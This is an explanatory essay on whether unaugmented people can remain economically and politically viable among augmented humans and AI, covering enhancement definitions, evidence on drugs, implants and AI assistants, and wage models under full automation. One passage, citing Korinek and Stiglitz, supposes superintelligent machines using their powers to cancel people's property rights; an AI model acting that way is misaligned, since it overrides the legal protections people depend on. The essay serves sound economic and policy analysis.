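# Could Unaugmented Humans Stay Economically and Politically Viable Among Augmented Humans and AI?

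## What it would mean for unaugmented people to remain viable

Human augmentation is the use of technology to raise the capacities of healthy people. It includes drugs that sharpen attention, electrodes in the brain, the selection of embryos for their genes and, on a broad definition, AI tools that people consult as they work and make decisions. Some people will decline some or all of these technologies, and others will want them but not get them. If AI systems and augmented people come to do most of the skilled work and make most of the important decisions, unaugmented people may struggle to earn a living, and governments may find it easy to ignore them. Bioethicists, economists and political theorists have each studied part of this problem, often without considering the parts the others study.

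### How the question arose

In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that people would extend their tools into living matter. Humanity would then split, with one branch perfecting ordinary human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, follows the idea from Bernal to the cyberpunk fiction of the 1980s, which made it familiar.

By the early 2000s, human augmentation had become a policy dispute. Transhumanists held that adults should be free to alter their own bodies and minds, and that parents should normally be free to choose enhancements for their children. Bioconservatives wanted broad bans. Much of the dispute was about whether augmentation would degrade the people who had it, but some of it concerned the effects on everyone else. The bioethicist George Annas and two co-authors proposed treating human cloning and heritable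 genetic modification as crimes against humanity. They argued that a new species would probably regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might strike first. Francis Fukuyama feared that augmentation could undermine the principle of equal dignity on which liberal democracy depends.

Bostrom (2005) replied for the transhumanists in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, arguing that laws already stop strong people from enslaving weak ones, even though people are not equally able. He also expected a continuum of differently modified people, overlapping with the unmodified, rather than two separate camps. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could gang up on the shortest tenth today, but they don't. In *Transhumanism*, his reply to Fukuyama, he added that enhancement should be as widely available and affordable as possible.

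The historian Yuval Noah Harari pictured the danger as irrelevance, rather than violence as Annas did. In *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) forecast a mass of people "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value", who would be unemployable and not merely unemployed. He added that wealth and power might end up with the few people who own the algorithms.

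The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that if people can buy intelligence, the richest will buy it first and pull away from the rest, partly because they fear other rich people will overtake them. They also asked how ordinary humans might "remain viable" beside much more productive beings. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people, and that AI could end that dependence without a sudden takeover.

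### Who counts as baseline

A baseline human is a person whose capacities have not been raised by implants, drugs, genetic selection or similar means. Augmentation is any technology that raises a healthy person's capacities, from external AI tools to brain implants. These definitions don't settle whether someone who asks an AI system questions all day is a baseline human, because that person uses an augmentation but has an unmodified body and brain. AI help can completely change the conclusions about baseline humans, so any claim about them has to specify whether they have it.

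Other writers put the boundary elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard sense in ethics as biomedical interventions that improve a person beyond what health requires, which excludes software and robots. Villa and El Ali (2026), in *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research*, define their engineering field by its aim of improving or expanding "baseline human functioning". They include everything from external tools to implants, and concede that critics can fairly call the field's core concepts vague. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, use "enhancement" only for changes to a person's own functioning and "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves decisions or mental performance. The wide sense, which includes external tools, is better for questions about livelihood, because an employer who pays for a finished contract has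 little reason to care whether the skill came from the lawyer or the lawyer's tools.

No definition of augmentation fits every case. Spectacles look like treatment because they bring weak sight back to normal, but some interventions can be treatment for one person and enhancement for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ankle surgery, which repairs an injured cyclist's ankle but gives a healthy cyclist an advantage. Vaccines are even harder to classify. Immunity to Covid-19 was not part of the normal human condition, so Erler and Müller class the vaccines as both therapy and enhancement. A rule that counted every vaccinated person as augmented would leave few unaugmented people.

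Healthy people take caffeine to be more alert, and the German bioethics centre DRZE notes that coffee and tea count as enhancement on a broad understanding of the word. It hardly matters that coffee drinkers are technically augmented, because nearly everyone can have coffee and its effect stays well within the ordinary human range. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose distinction Blackford adopts, separates moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, from radical enhancement, which takes them far past it. An unaugmented person has no problem competing with coffee drinkers but might have one competing with people whose intellect dramatically exceeds Einstein's.

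Smartphones make it hard to say where a person ends and an augmentation begins. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, who has a damaged memory, looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that both of them believe the museum is at that address, and that the notebook is therefore part of Otto's mind. Clark's conditions for counting a resource as part of the mind are that it is reliably available, easy to reach and more or less automatically trusted by its owner. Many people's phones meet these conditions. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark goes further and treats building such hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature. If so, unaided humans barely exist. The usual reply is that a calculator does not improve anyone's arithmetic,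 because they are no better at it once the calculator is taken away.

An always-on AI adviser is a hard case for that reply. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a system that would monitor a person's physiology, mental state and surroundings, warn of likely bias and suggest what to do. Its user might make far better decisions than an unaided neighbour while the system is on, but worse ones once it is off, after years of deferring to it. Whether this person is augmented depends on whether anyone can switch the system off.

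Brain implants, which otherwise seem the clearest case of augmentation, are harder to classify when the user is paralysed. An implant that lets a patient move a cursor by thought restores their ability to use a computer, but it does so in a way that no unmodified person can. Embryo selection is hard to classify for a different reason. It involves choosing one embryo from several without altering anyone, so the resulting child has no earlier, lower level of capacity to compare with. The definition still counts that child as augmented, though the child did not choose this and cannot reverse it.

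People also end up unaugmented for different reasons. Some refuse because of faith, taste, caution or principle. Others cannot afford augmentation, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to depend on technology that has entered the public domain, which lags further behind the best available when innovation is faster. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business describes Harari's useless class as people who cannot afford the upgrades. A third group wants augmentation and can afford it, but is physically unsuited to it. Surgery to implant electrodes can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage, and for some patients the risk would be too high. Erler and Müller point out that brain-reading devices may also suit some people's brain activity less well than others'.

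Subsidizing augmentation helps people who cannot pay for it, but it does nothing for people whose bodies rule it out, and it may harm people who refuse it. *A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights* objects to a proposed legal right of equal access to mental augmentation because, once access is general, new standards at work, in education and in social life put pressure on everyone who would have preferred to stay as they were. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, wants much more augmentation than that and works for a neurotechnology company, but concedes the point, writing that the stakes include "whether some people can afford not to change". Bostrom's remedy of wide and cheap access therefore does not solve the problem for people who refuse augmentation.

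### What they would need to keep

The phrase "useless class" conflates having no job, no income and no power. Harari himself separated the first two when he said it would probably be feasible to feed and support people who contributed nothing.

Economic viability means being able to secure a decent living over a lifetime from wages, property or dependable transfers such as a state pension or a basic income. Any one of these sources is enough. A retired teacher on a good pension has no wage but is still viable, at least while the pension lasts.

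Political viability also has three parts, but here one is probably not enough. Equal status means having the same legal rights as everyone else. Participation means being able to follow and influence public decisions, through voting and in other ways. Leverage is the ability to make the powerful worse off by withholding work, taxes, military service or consent. People who have the vote but no leverage keep it only as long as others choose to honour it.

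People can also be economically viable without being politically viable. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a future state funded by AI revenue with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have little need for their citizens' labour. The paper describes most citizens of such states as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens have generally lived well on oil money but had very little say in how their country is run. If AI revenue worked the same way, unaugmented people would live comfortably but have little political influence.

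Four terms from economics and computing come up constantly in this debate.

- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do all economically valuable work that people do. The word "all" matters. AI that does nine-tenths of jobs leaves people the other tenth, where their pay might even rise, whereas AGI leaves no job that only a person can do.
- Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI, measured in operations per second. It limits how much AI labour can exist at one time, much as population limits human labour.
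- The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States, where it has held steady for over a century. A falling share need not mean falling pay: if national income triples while the labour share halves, workers as a group still take home one and a half times as much.
- Marginal product is what one extra worker adds to output, and its value caps the wage. If a fifth baker brings a bakery another $180 a day after ingredients, the owner will pay up to $180 for one. If a machine can do the same job for $20 a day, the owner will pay a baker no more than $20.

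A person's absolute position is how well they live, and their relative position is their share of total wealth or power. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 in a country with a national income of $50 billion. A generation later, after adjusting for inflation, she earns $100,000 and national income is $1 trillion. Her income has doubled, but her share of national income has fallen from one part in a million to one part in ten million.

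Whether she should mind depends on what she has to buy. Goods that machines make will probably be cheap, but nobody can make much more land. If landowners keep collecting the same fraction of national income, the rent on a plot rises twentyfold, and a home site that cost her $10,000 a year now costs $200,000, which is double her income. She is ruined if she rents the plot but fine if she owned it all along. Kulveit and colleagues call the owner's condition relative disempowerment and the tenant's absolute disempowerment, and they expect competition for scarce land, energy and raw materials to be one of the ways the first turns into the second.

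### The argument for pessimism

The case that baseline humans cannot stay viable joins the economists' worry to the political one. It runs as follows.

1. AI and augmented people outcompete baseline humans at paid work.
2. Baseline humans must then live from property or transfers, and both depend on political protection.
3. That protection rests on their equal status, their ability to take part and their leverage.
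4. All three weaken.
5. So baseline humans must augment or be marginalised, that is, survive without meaningful income of their own or influence over the rules they live under.

Each premise can fail separately. The first is false if people keep earning a wage, either because buyers want some work done by a human or because compute is too scarce to do everything. The premise about political protection is harder to deny. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that ordinary humans could survive by holding on to land and other scarce resources that the law bars them from selling, but they add in a footnote that this assumes superintelligent machines do not use their powers to cancel the property rights. The third premise may overlook the self-interest of augmented people. They will own property too, and a court that voids one class's deeds makes everyone else's less secure, so their self-interest might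 partly protect baseline humans. The fourth premise can fail because supports can weaken without failing completely. Bostrom's point about existing law applies to status in particular, since courts already protect people of very unequal ability.

A chain of premises like this can be less likely to hold than any single premise in it. Someone who gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about 41%. But they probably aren't independent. Kulveit and colleagues stress that economic power brings political influence, which brings more economic power, so losing one makes losing the other more likely. If the four premises were either all true or all false, the figure would be 80%. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists may be about how strongly the premises depend on one another.

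*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios on different grounds, noting that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They do assume this, but AI has kept improving quickly through 2026, and the political premises about how institutions respond look more open to doubt than the technical one.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that augmenting would help, which its defenders seldom state. The first premise groups AI and augmented people together as competitors of baseline humans, as though augmented people would keep pace with AI. If AI outcompetes augmented people too, an implant brings at most a few years of higher pay, and a person who refuses one gives up very little.

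## How much advantage augmentation gives, beside what AI can do

Drugs, brain stimulation and embryo selection seem to give people fairly little advantage, so those who refuse them probably lose little. Nobody has yet tested whether an implant makes a healthy person better at their work. AI assistants help more, but AI systems can also do a growing number of jobs without the person they were assisting.

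### Drugs and brain stimulation

Healthy people who hope to think better with drugs mostly take methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin for attention disorders), amphetamine or modafinil, which keeps people awake. Researchers usually report the drugs' effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

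*How Effective Are Pharmaceuticals for Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled the placebo-controlled trials of modafinil, methylphenidate and amphetamine. Modafinil raised performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Methylphenidate raised it by 0.21 overall and by about 0.43 on tests of recall. Amphetamine had no reliable effect.

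Some older figures are much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites an effect of 1.4 standard deviations for methylphenidate, which would lift an average person past 90% of the population. That is hard to believe, because a drug that strong would show up in exam results. *Neuroenhancement* (Erler and Forlini, 2020) describes research that followed students over four years and found no improvement in grades among those who took prescription drugs to study. Students who abstained improved the most. Struggling students may be more likely to try the drugs, so this doesn't prove that the drugs do nothing, but a large benefit should still have been visible. Even *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

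Racine, Sattler and Boehlen (2021) point out in *Cognitive Enhancement* that modafinil helps sleep-deprived people more than rested ones. Its main use at work may therefore be to keep a tired surgeon functioning through the night, while a rested accountant would get much less from it. They also warn that laboratory gains may not carry over to real jobs. A 2017 chess trial by Franke and colleagues shows one way this can happen. Players on modafinil or methylphenidate thought longer about their moves, and their results improved only after the researchers adjusted for games lost on time.

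The evidence for brain stimulation is even weaker. The cheap version, transcranial direct current stimulation, passes a weak current through the scalp, and hobbyists use it at home. Erler and Forlini list reports of better attention, memory and multitasking, but describe the data as inconsistent. In 2015, Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on cognition. Longer courses might work better, but there is no dependable figure for how much a healthy worker would gain.

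### Embryo selection

Parents who use IVF can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for a trait such as intelligence. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

*i* × 15 × √(*r*² / 2)

where *i* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws usually beats the average, and *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The division by two is there because full siblings have only about half the genetic variation of the whole population.

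With five embryos, *i* is about 1.16. If the score predicts 5% of the variation, the expected gain is 2.8 points. Ten embryos raise it to only 3.7, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Better prediction helps more. A score that predicted 20% of the variation would give 5.5 points with five embryos. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time.

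Any single family could gain much more or much less than this. Karavani and colleagues tested the method on large families and found that the child with the top genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. The formula also somewhat overstates the expected gain. Genetic scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because the scores also reflect differences in upbringing, and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth.

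Two people picked at random differ by about 17 IQ points on average. A child who gained three or even six points from embryo selection would be well within the range of ability that people already compete against, and would not start work until the 2040s.

### Implants

A brain-computer interface records brain signals and turns them into commands for a machine. The people who have one implanted today are patients. Neuralink said in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in its trials (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). US regulators have cleared the company to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device, but they have not approved the implant. A September 2026 copy of Neuralink's trial list includes trials for paralysis, severe speech loss and blindness, and none for healthy volunteers.

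Patients can benefit enormously. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he communicated close to 2 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, and that the system got over 99% of words right in controlled tests. Neuralink's users have typed at 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which relays the company's own figures. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute.

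A fast typist manages 120 words a minute without surgery. Brain implants come closer to able-bodied performance in cursor control than in typing. Neuralink puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second and says that several of its users have exceeded that range. That is remarkable for someone who cannot move their hands, but it gives everyone else very little reason to have an operation.

The risks of brain implants are also poorly understood. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the evidence and found small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. Tu advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe. A paralysed patient might reasonably accept that uncertainty to be able to talk to their family, but an office worker who can already type has much less reason to accept it.

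Implants might eventually improve memory or reasoning directly, which would help far more than faster typing. Erler and Forlini mention early research suggesting that implants could improve memory. But the volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, so the results are weak evidence of what healthy people would gain.

### The bandwidth argument

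Supporters of implants for healthy people mostly rely on an argument about speed. AI systems keep getting more capable, while people still direct them by typing, clicking and talking. If these slow channels hold people back, a fast link between brain and machine would let them keep up. Musk has described this as Neuralink's purpose, complaining that "we have a bandwidth problem". *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026) goes further, arguing that people must connect their values and intentions directly to AI while they can still set the terms, or permanently lose their say.

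The argument assumes that people think much faster than they can express themselves. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects decades of measurements that suggest otherwise. It counts only information that makes a difference to the task. For example, how hard a typist hits a key doesn't count, because the letter is the same. English text is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, so a fast typist, at 120 words a minute and five characters a word, produces about 10 bits per second.

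Slow fingers might explain that number, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which the hands matter less. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits of information, and one record holder took it in after roughly 5.5 seconds of inspection, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions take in between 5 and 18 bits per second, depending on the event. People are therefore not far faster at taking in information than at acting on it, as they should be if the hands were the bottleneck.

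The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech across 17 languages and up to 50 for recognising objects. The estimates vary partly because researchers differ in how much of a message they treat as predictable. This variation matters little here, because supporters of the bandwidth argument hope for gains of a hundredfold or more. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

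*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why better hardware might not change this. An implant with more electrodes lets software record and decode more brain activity, but the user still has to decide what to say. The language areas of the brain may activate several candidate words before a person settles on one. A system that sent all of them would transmit more data without expressing more of what the person wanted to say. Jiang therefore expects gains at first, from bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, until the limit becomes how fast users can form and confirm their intentions.

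There are two reasons not to treat the question as closed. First, every measurement so far comes from people acting through an ordinary body, and Jiang accepts that there might be a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that nobody has been able to measure. Second, people want more from a link than speed at tasks. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that human behaviour runs at tens of bits per second but argues that high-capacity implants are still worth building, because hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is nothing like seeing it. Angle's company, Paradromics, makes implants, so he has an obvious interest, but the point seems right. It is a reason to want an implant for the experience, but it doesn't support the claim that implants let people keep up with AI.

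Even with a much faster link, people would still need time to understand the work they had ordered. Giving orders takes very little bandwidth, since a company director can set thousands of people to work with one sentence. But a language model writing 50 words a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial system, produces 180,000 words in an hour. A person reading 240 words a minute would need twelve and a half hours to read them. An implant would help with this only if it made people understand faster, and nobody has shown that one can.

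### AI assistants

Of all the kinds of augmentation, AI assistants have the best evidence of practical benefit, because researchers have measured them in real jobs.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that those with access to an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners and less skilled workers gained the most, around 30%, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster, with a small drop in quality. The assistant was trained on the conversations of the company's best workers, so it partly gave beginners access to what the experts already knew. In this kind of job, AI makes its users more equal in performance and puts anyone who refuses it at a greater disadvantage.

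Experts have sometimes done worse with AI. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date. METR repeated the trial with newer ones and reported in February 2026 that programmers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many programmers had become unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

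These trials measure people who do a task with some help from AI, so they provide very little evidence about people who hand over the whole task, which is increasingly common.

### What AI does without a person

AI is already far faster than humans when both are measured in bits per second. At one bit per character, the model writing 50 words a second produces about 250 bits per second, 25 times as much as a fast typist, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. Speed is useless if the output is bad, but Zheng and Meister note that when AI systems play people at the computer game StarCraft, the organisers have to slow the AI down to a rate of action that humans can sustain.

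A better measure is the length of task that AI can finish alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps themselves. In early 2025, the best agent succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would be around seven hours in late 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend seems to have held or sped up.

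These results may not generalize beyond software, where work is easy to check, because AI has improved fastest where checking is easy. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs, and in the 2025 tests, the tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time were much shorter. Still, the length of task that AI could complete half the time grew about tenfold in less than two years, from under an hour's work to a day's work. None of the biological augmentations has produced a measured gain of even half a standard deviation.

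### When a person still improves the result

If a person working with AI always beat AI alone, the size of that gap would matter less, because everyone could stay useful by using AI. Chess used to be the standard example. In the 2000s a strong player with a computer could beat the computer playing alone, but engines then improved until human advice was more likely to hurt than help.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions. Most of the experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, so people probably start out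 ahead in fewer tasks now.

In two medical studies, AI alone did better than people using it. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases in a trial published in 2024. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. In 2025, Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the public. Language models given full case descriptions identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Some users left out important symptoms, and others missed correct suggestions.

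Bean's result can also support keeping people involved. Real patients don't arrive with a complete written summary, and a good doctor knows what to ask and notices what the patient hasn't mentioned. Someone who supplies information the AI lacks can improve the diagnosis even if they are worse at diagnosing than the AI, at least until the AI can get that information itself.

Checking the AI's answers is a less secure role. Suppose an AI gets 95 cases in 100 right. A reviewer catches three of its five mistakes but wrongly overturns four of its correct answers, so together they get 94 right, one fewer than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 99, the reviewer can improve the result only by catching the one remaining mistake without overturning any correct answers. People may still have good reasons to keep a human in charge, such as accountability, but doing so won't necessarily produce better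 answers.

### Which gap is larger

On present evidence, the gap between any human and AI matters much more than the gap between unaugmented and biologically augmented humans. Drugs and embryo selection give gains well within the normal range of differences between colleagues, and implants have so far restored abilities that healthy people already have. AI has improved far more in two years than any of these technologies is likely to improve people in the next ten.

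This changes the first premise of the argument for pessimism, which treats AI and augmented people as a single group of competitors. Unaugmented people face little competition from colleagues with implants and more from colleagues who use AI well, but they can usually use the same AI through a phone or keyboard. People who refuse both augmentation and AI give up a real advantage for as long as people with AI are still worth hiring. After that, everyone's wages depend on more than ability.

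Several developments could reverse the answer. The most dramatic would be whole-brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular person's brain. In principle, the copy could be duplicated and could think faster than the original, which would free it from the ten-bit limit. Unmodified people might then face human competitors as fast and numerous as AI. No one has come close to emulating a human brain.

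Very large genetic gains are a second possibility. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of selection, over successive generations of embryos grown in the laboratory, might raise IQ by up to 65 points. This optimistically assumes that the gains would keep adding up. People with gains that large would be a serious problem for baseline humans in any competition that AI had not already won. But they would need about twenty years to grow up, and AI will keep advancing in that time unless governments hold it back.

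Restrictions on AI could bring back the gap between people much sooner. If governments stopped AI progress, modest differences between people would matter for longer. If governments or AI companies reserved the best systems for a small group, that group would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, even without implants.

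## Wages when machines can do every job

When AI can do every job, employers may still hire unaugmented humans if their wages are low enough. Whether those wages would be enough to live on depends mainly on the price of compute and on whether people and machines compete for resources in fixed supply, such as land.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual argument that people will keep good jobs relies on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in producing a thing if they give up less to produce it than others do, even if the others are better at it.

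Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 60 reports or cook 20 meals, while a woman can write one report or cook four meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up three reports for each meal it cooks, while she gives up only a quarter of a report. If she cooks four meals, she saves the machine 12 minutes, in which it can write 12 more reports. If she writes instead, she adds one. Total output is larger when she cooks, so some price for her cooking must leave both her and the machine's owner better off.

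That price might be very low. Suppose the machine rents for $100 an hour, and a meal it cooks takes $5 of machine time and $5 of ingredients. Nobody will pay her more than $5 a meal for the cooking, so she earns at most $20 an hour, enough for two meals. Then machines become plentiful and the rent falls to $2 an hour, but ingredients still cost $5 because farmland is scarce. The machine time for a meal now costs 10 cents, so she earns at most 40 cents an hour. A meal costs $5.10, so she has to work almost 13 hours to buy one. Her comparative advantage hasn't changed, since each meal the machine cooks still means three fewer reports.

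Barnett (2025) also argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. The principle shows that people do better by trading than by not trading. But someone who owns no land and couldn't feed themselves without trading may do better by trading and still not earn enough to eat.

The economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good wages, but thinks it could produce them if compute stays limited. In his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished 2026), he imagines an hour of compute that could produce either $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times as productive, but using it as a doctor means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering, so the human keeps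 the job.

The example works only while compute is that valuable. If enough new chips arrive to bring the price down to $700, a patient gains $300 from an appointment with the AI but only $200 from a human doctor who works for free. Smith replies that compute won't become that cheap, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. He may be right, but that is a forecast about demand and doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

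### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AGI arrived and compute kept growing without limit. In his model, either people or compute can do any kind of work:

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replicate one person)

Suppose replicating a bookkeeper's work takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. A firm with two human bookkeepers and 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second of compute can then do as much bookkeeping as five people. AGI means the compute needed is finite for every job, though it could be so large that automating the job isn't worthwhile.

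Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include food and energy production, science and national security. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests the arts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples.

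Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose instead that they did only half of these kinds of work and people did the rest. As compute grew, the machines' output would grow, but people's output would be limited by the size of the population. The work left to people would hold back the whole economy, and its price would rise until it became profitable to use some compute for it.

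This is consistent with comparative advantage because, as Restrepo points out, the theory requires only one side to specialize. Machines are like a large country that trades with a small one. The large country may make both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

Once machines do some of the same work as people, hiring a person saves the compute that would otherwise have done their job. In a competitive market, that gives

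wage = price of compute × compute needed to replicate the worker

If replicating an electrician's work takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that much compute rents for $30 an hour, she earns $30 an hour. If she can do several jobs, the one that takes the most compute to replicate pays her the most. People doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because employers would automate their work if they earned more. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses a different model but also ties the pay of replaceable workers to the price of AI while firms are switching to it.

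The formula implies that better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages. If every job comes to need a tenth as much compute, each unit of compute produces ten times as much and is worth ten times as much, so the electrician's wage stays the same. But if the progress is mostly in her own job, the compute needed to replace her falls tenfold while the price of compute hardly changes. Her wage then falls from $30 an hour to about $3, unless she can switch to a job that still takes a lot of compute.

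### Labour's shrinking share

In Restrepo's model, output grows with compute but wages don't, so the labour share of national income tends to zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people supply 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. That is half of the combined total when machines supply the same amount, and about 0.8% when machines supply 10²⁸. The labour share can be no larger than this fraction. Total pay can be the same in both cases, even though machines supply 125 times as much in the second.

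These figures are very rough. If a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, people still supply 44% of total computation when machines perform 10²⁸ operations per second. But replicating an accountant's work may take far less compute than replicating their brain, in which case the labour share would collapse much sooner.

The model also assumes that compute will keep growing. Using a 2023 estimate, Restrepo puts the world's current total at about 10²¹ operations per second, which would have to double about 16 times to match 8 billion brains at the lower figure. In *Discussion*, their comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can keep growing so easily. They note that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013. But they also show that better algorithms improved language models between 2014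 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Slower chip progress might therefore delay Restrepo's outcome without preventing it.

Wages have risen before while labour's share of income fell. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, attribute 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, because the automation that lowered it also raised output. This is weak evidence about AGI, because people still had to run the machines in that period.

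Restrepo's own extension of the model gives a better reason for hope. If AI also does science, technology improves and every unit of compute and labour produces more, which the formula implies will raise wages too. For example, if compute grows by 30% a year and technology improves by 10%, output grows by roughly 40% and wages by 10%. The labour share still tends to zero, but people earn steadily more from their work.

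Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before AGI. If 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as before. If workers outside the zone earned less than that, someone could make money by setting up such a zone, so competition should keep total wages at least at the old level.

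This argument covers only the total, so people with particular skills can still lose a great deal. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas workers today would be moving from partial to full automation. They are unsure whether that move would help workers, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they add to output. Another weakness of the zone is that its residents would need land and energy.

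### Augmented and baseline pay

Restrepo doesn't discuss augmented people, but we can infer their wages from his formula. Suppose replicating a baseline worker's work takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that much compute rents for $20 an hour. That worker would earn $20 an hour. An augmented worker who does twice as much work would take twice the compute to replicate, and so would earn $40 an hour.

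Augmented workers earn more but no longer push down baseline workers' wages, because the price of compute sets the price of work. If all 8 billion people doubled their output when machines supplied 10²⁸ operations per second, the combined output of people and machines would rise by less than 1%. The price of compute would barely change, and a baseline worker would still earn about $20.

By the same reasoning, the augmentation is worth no more than the compute it replaces. Anyone who owned 10¹⁶ operations per second of computing capacity could rent it out for the same extra $20 an hour, before running costs. An unaugmented person with enough savings to buy that capacity could therefore match the augmented worker's income without surgery.

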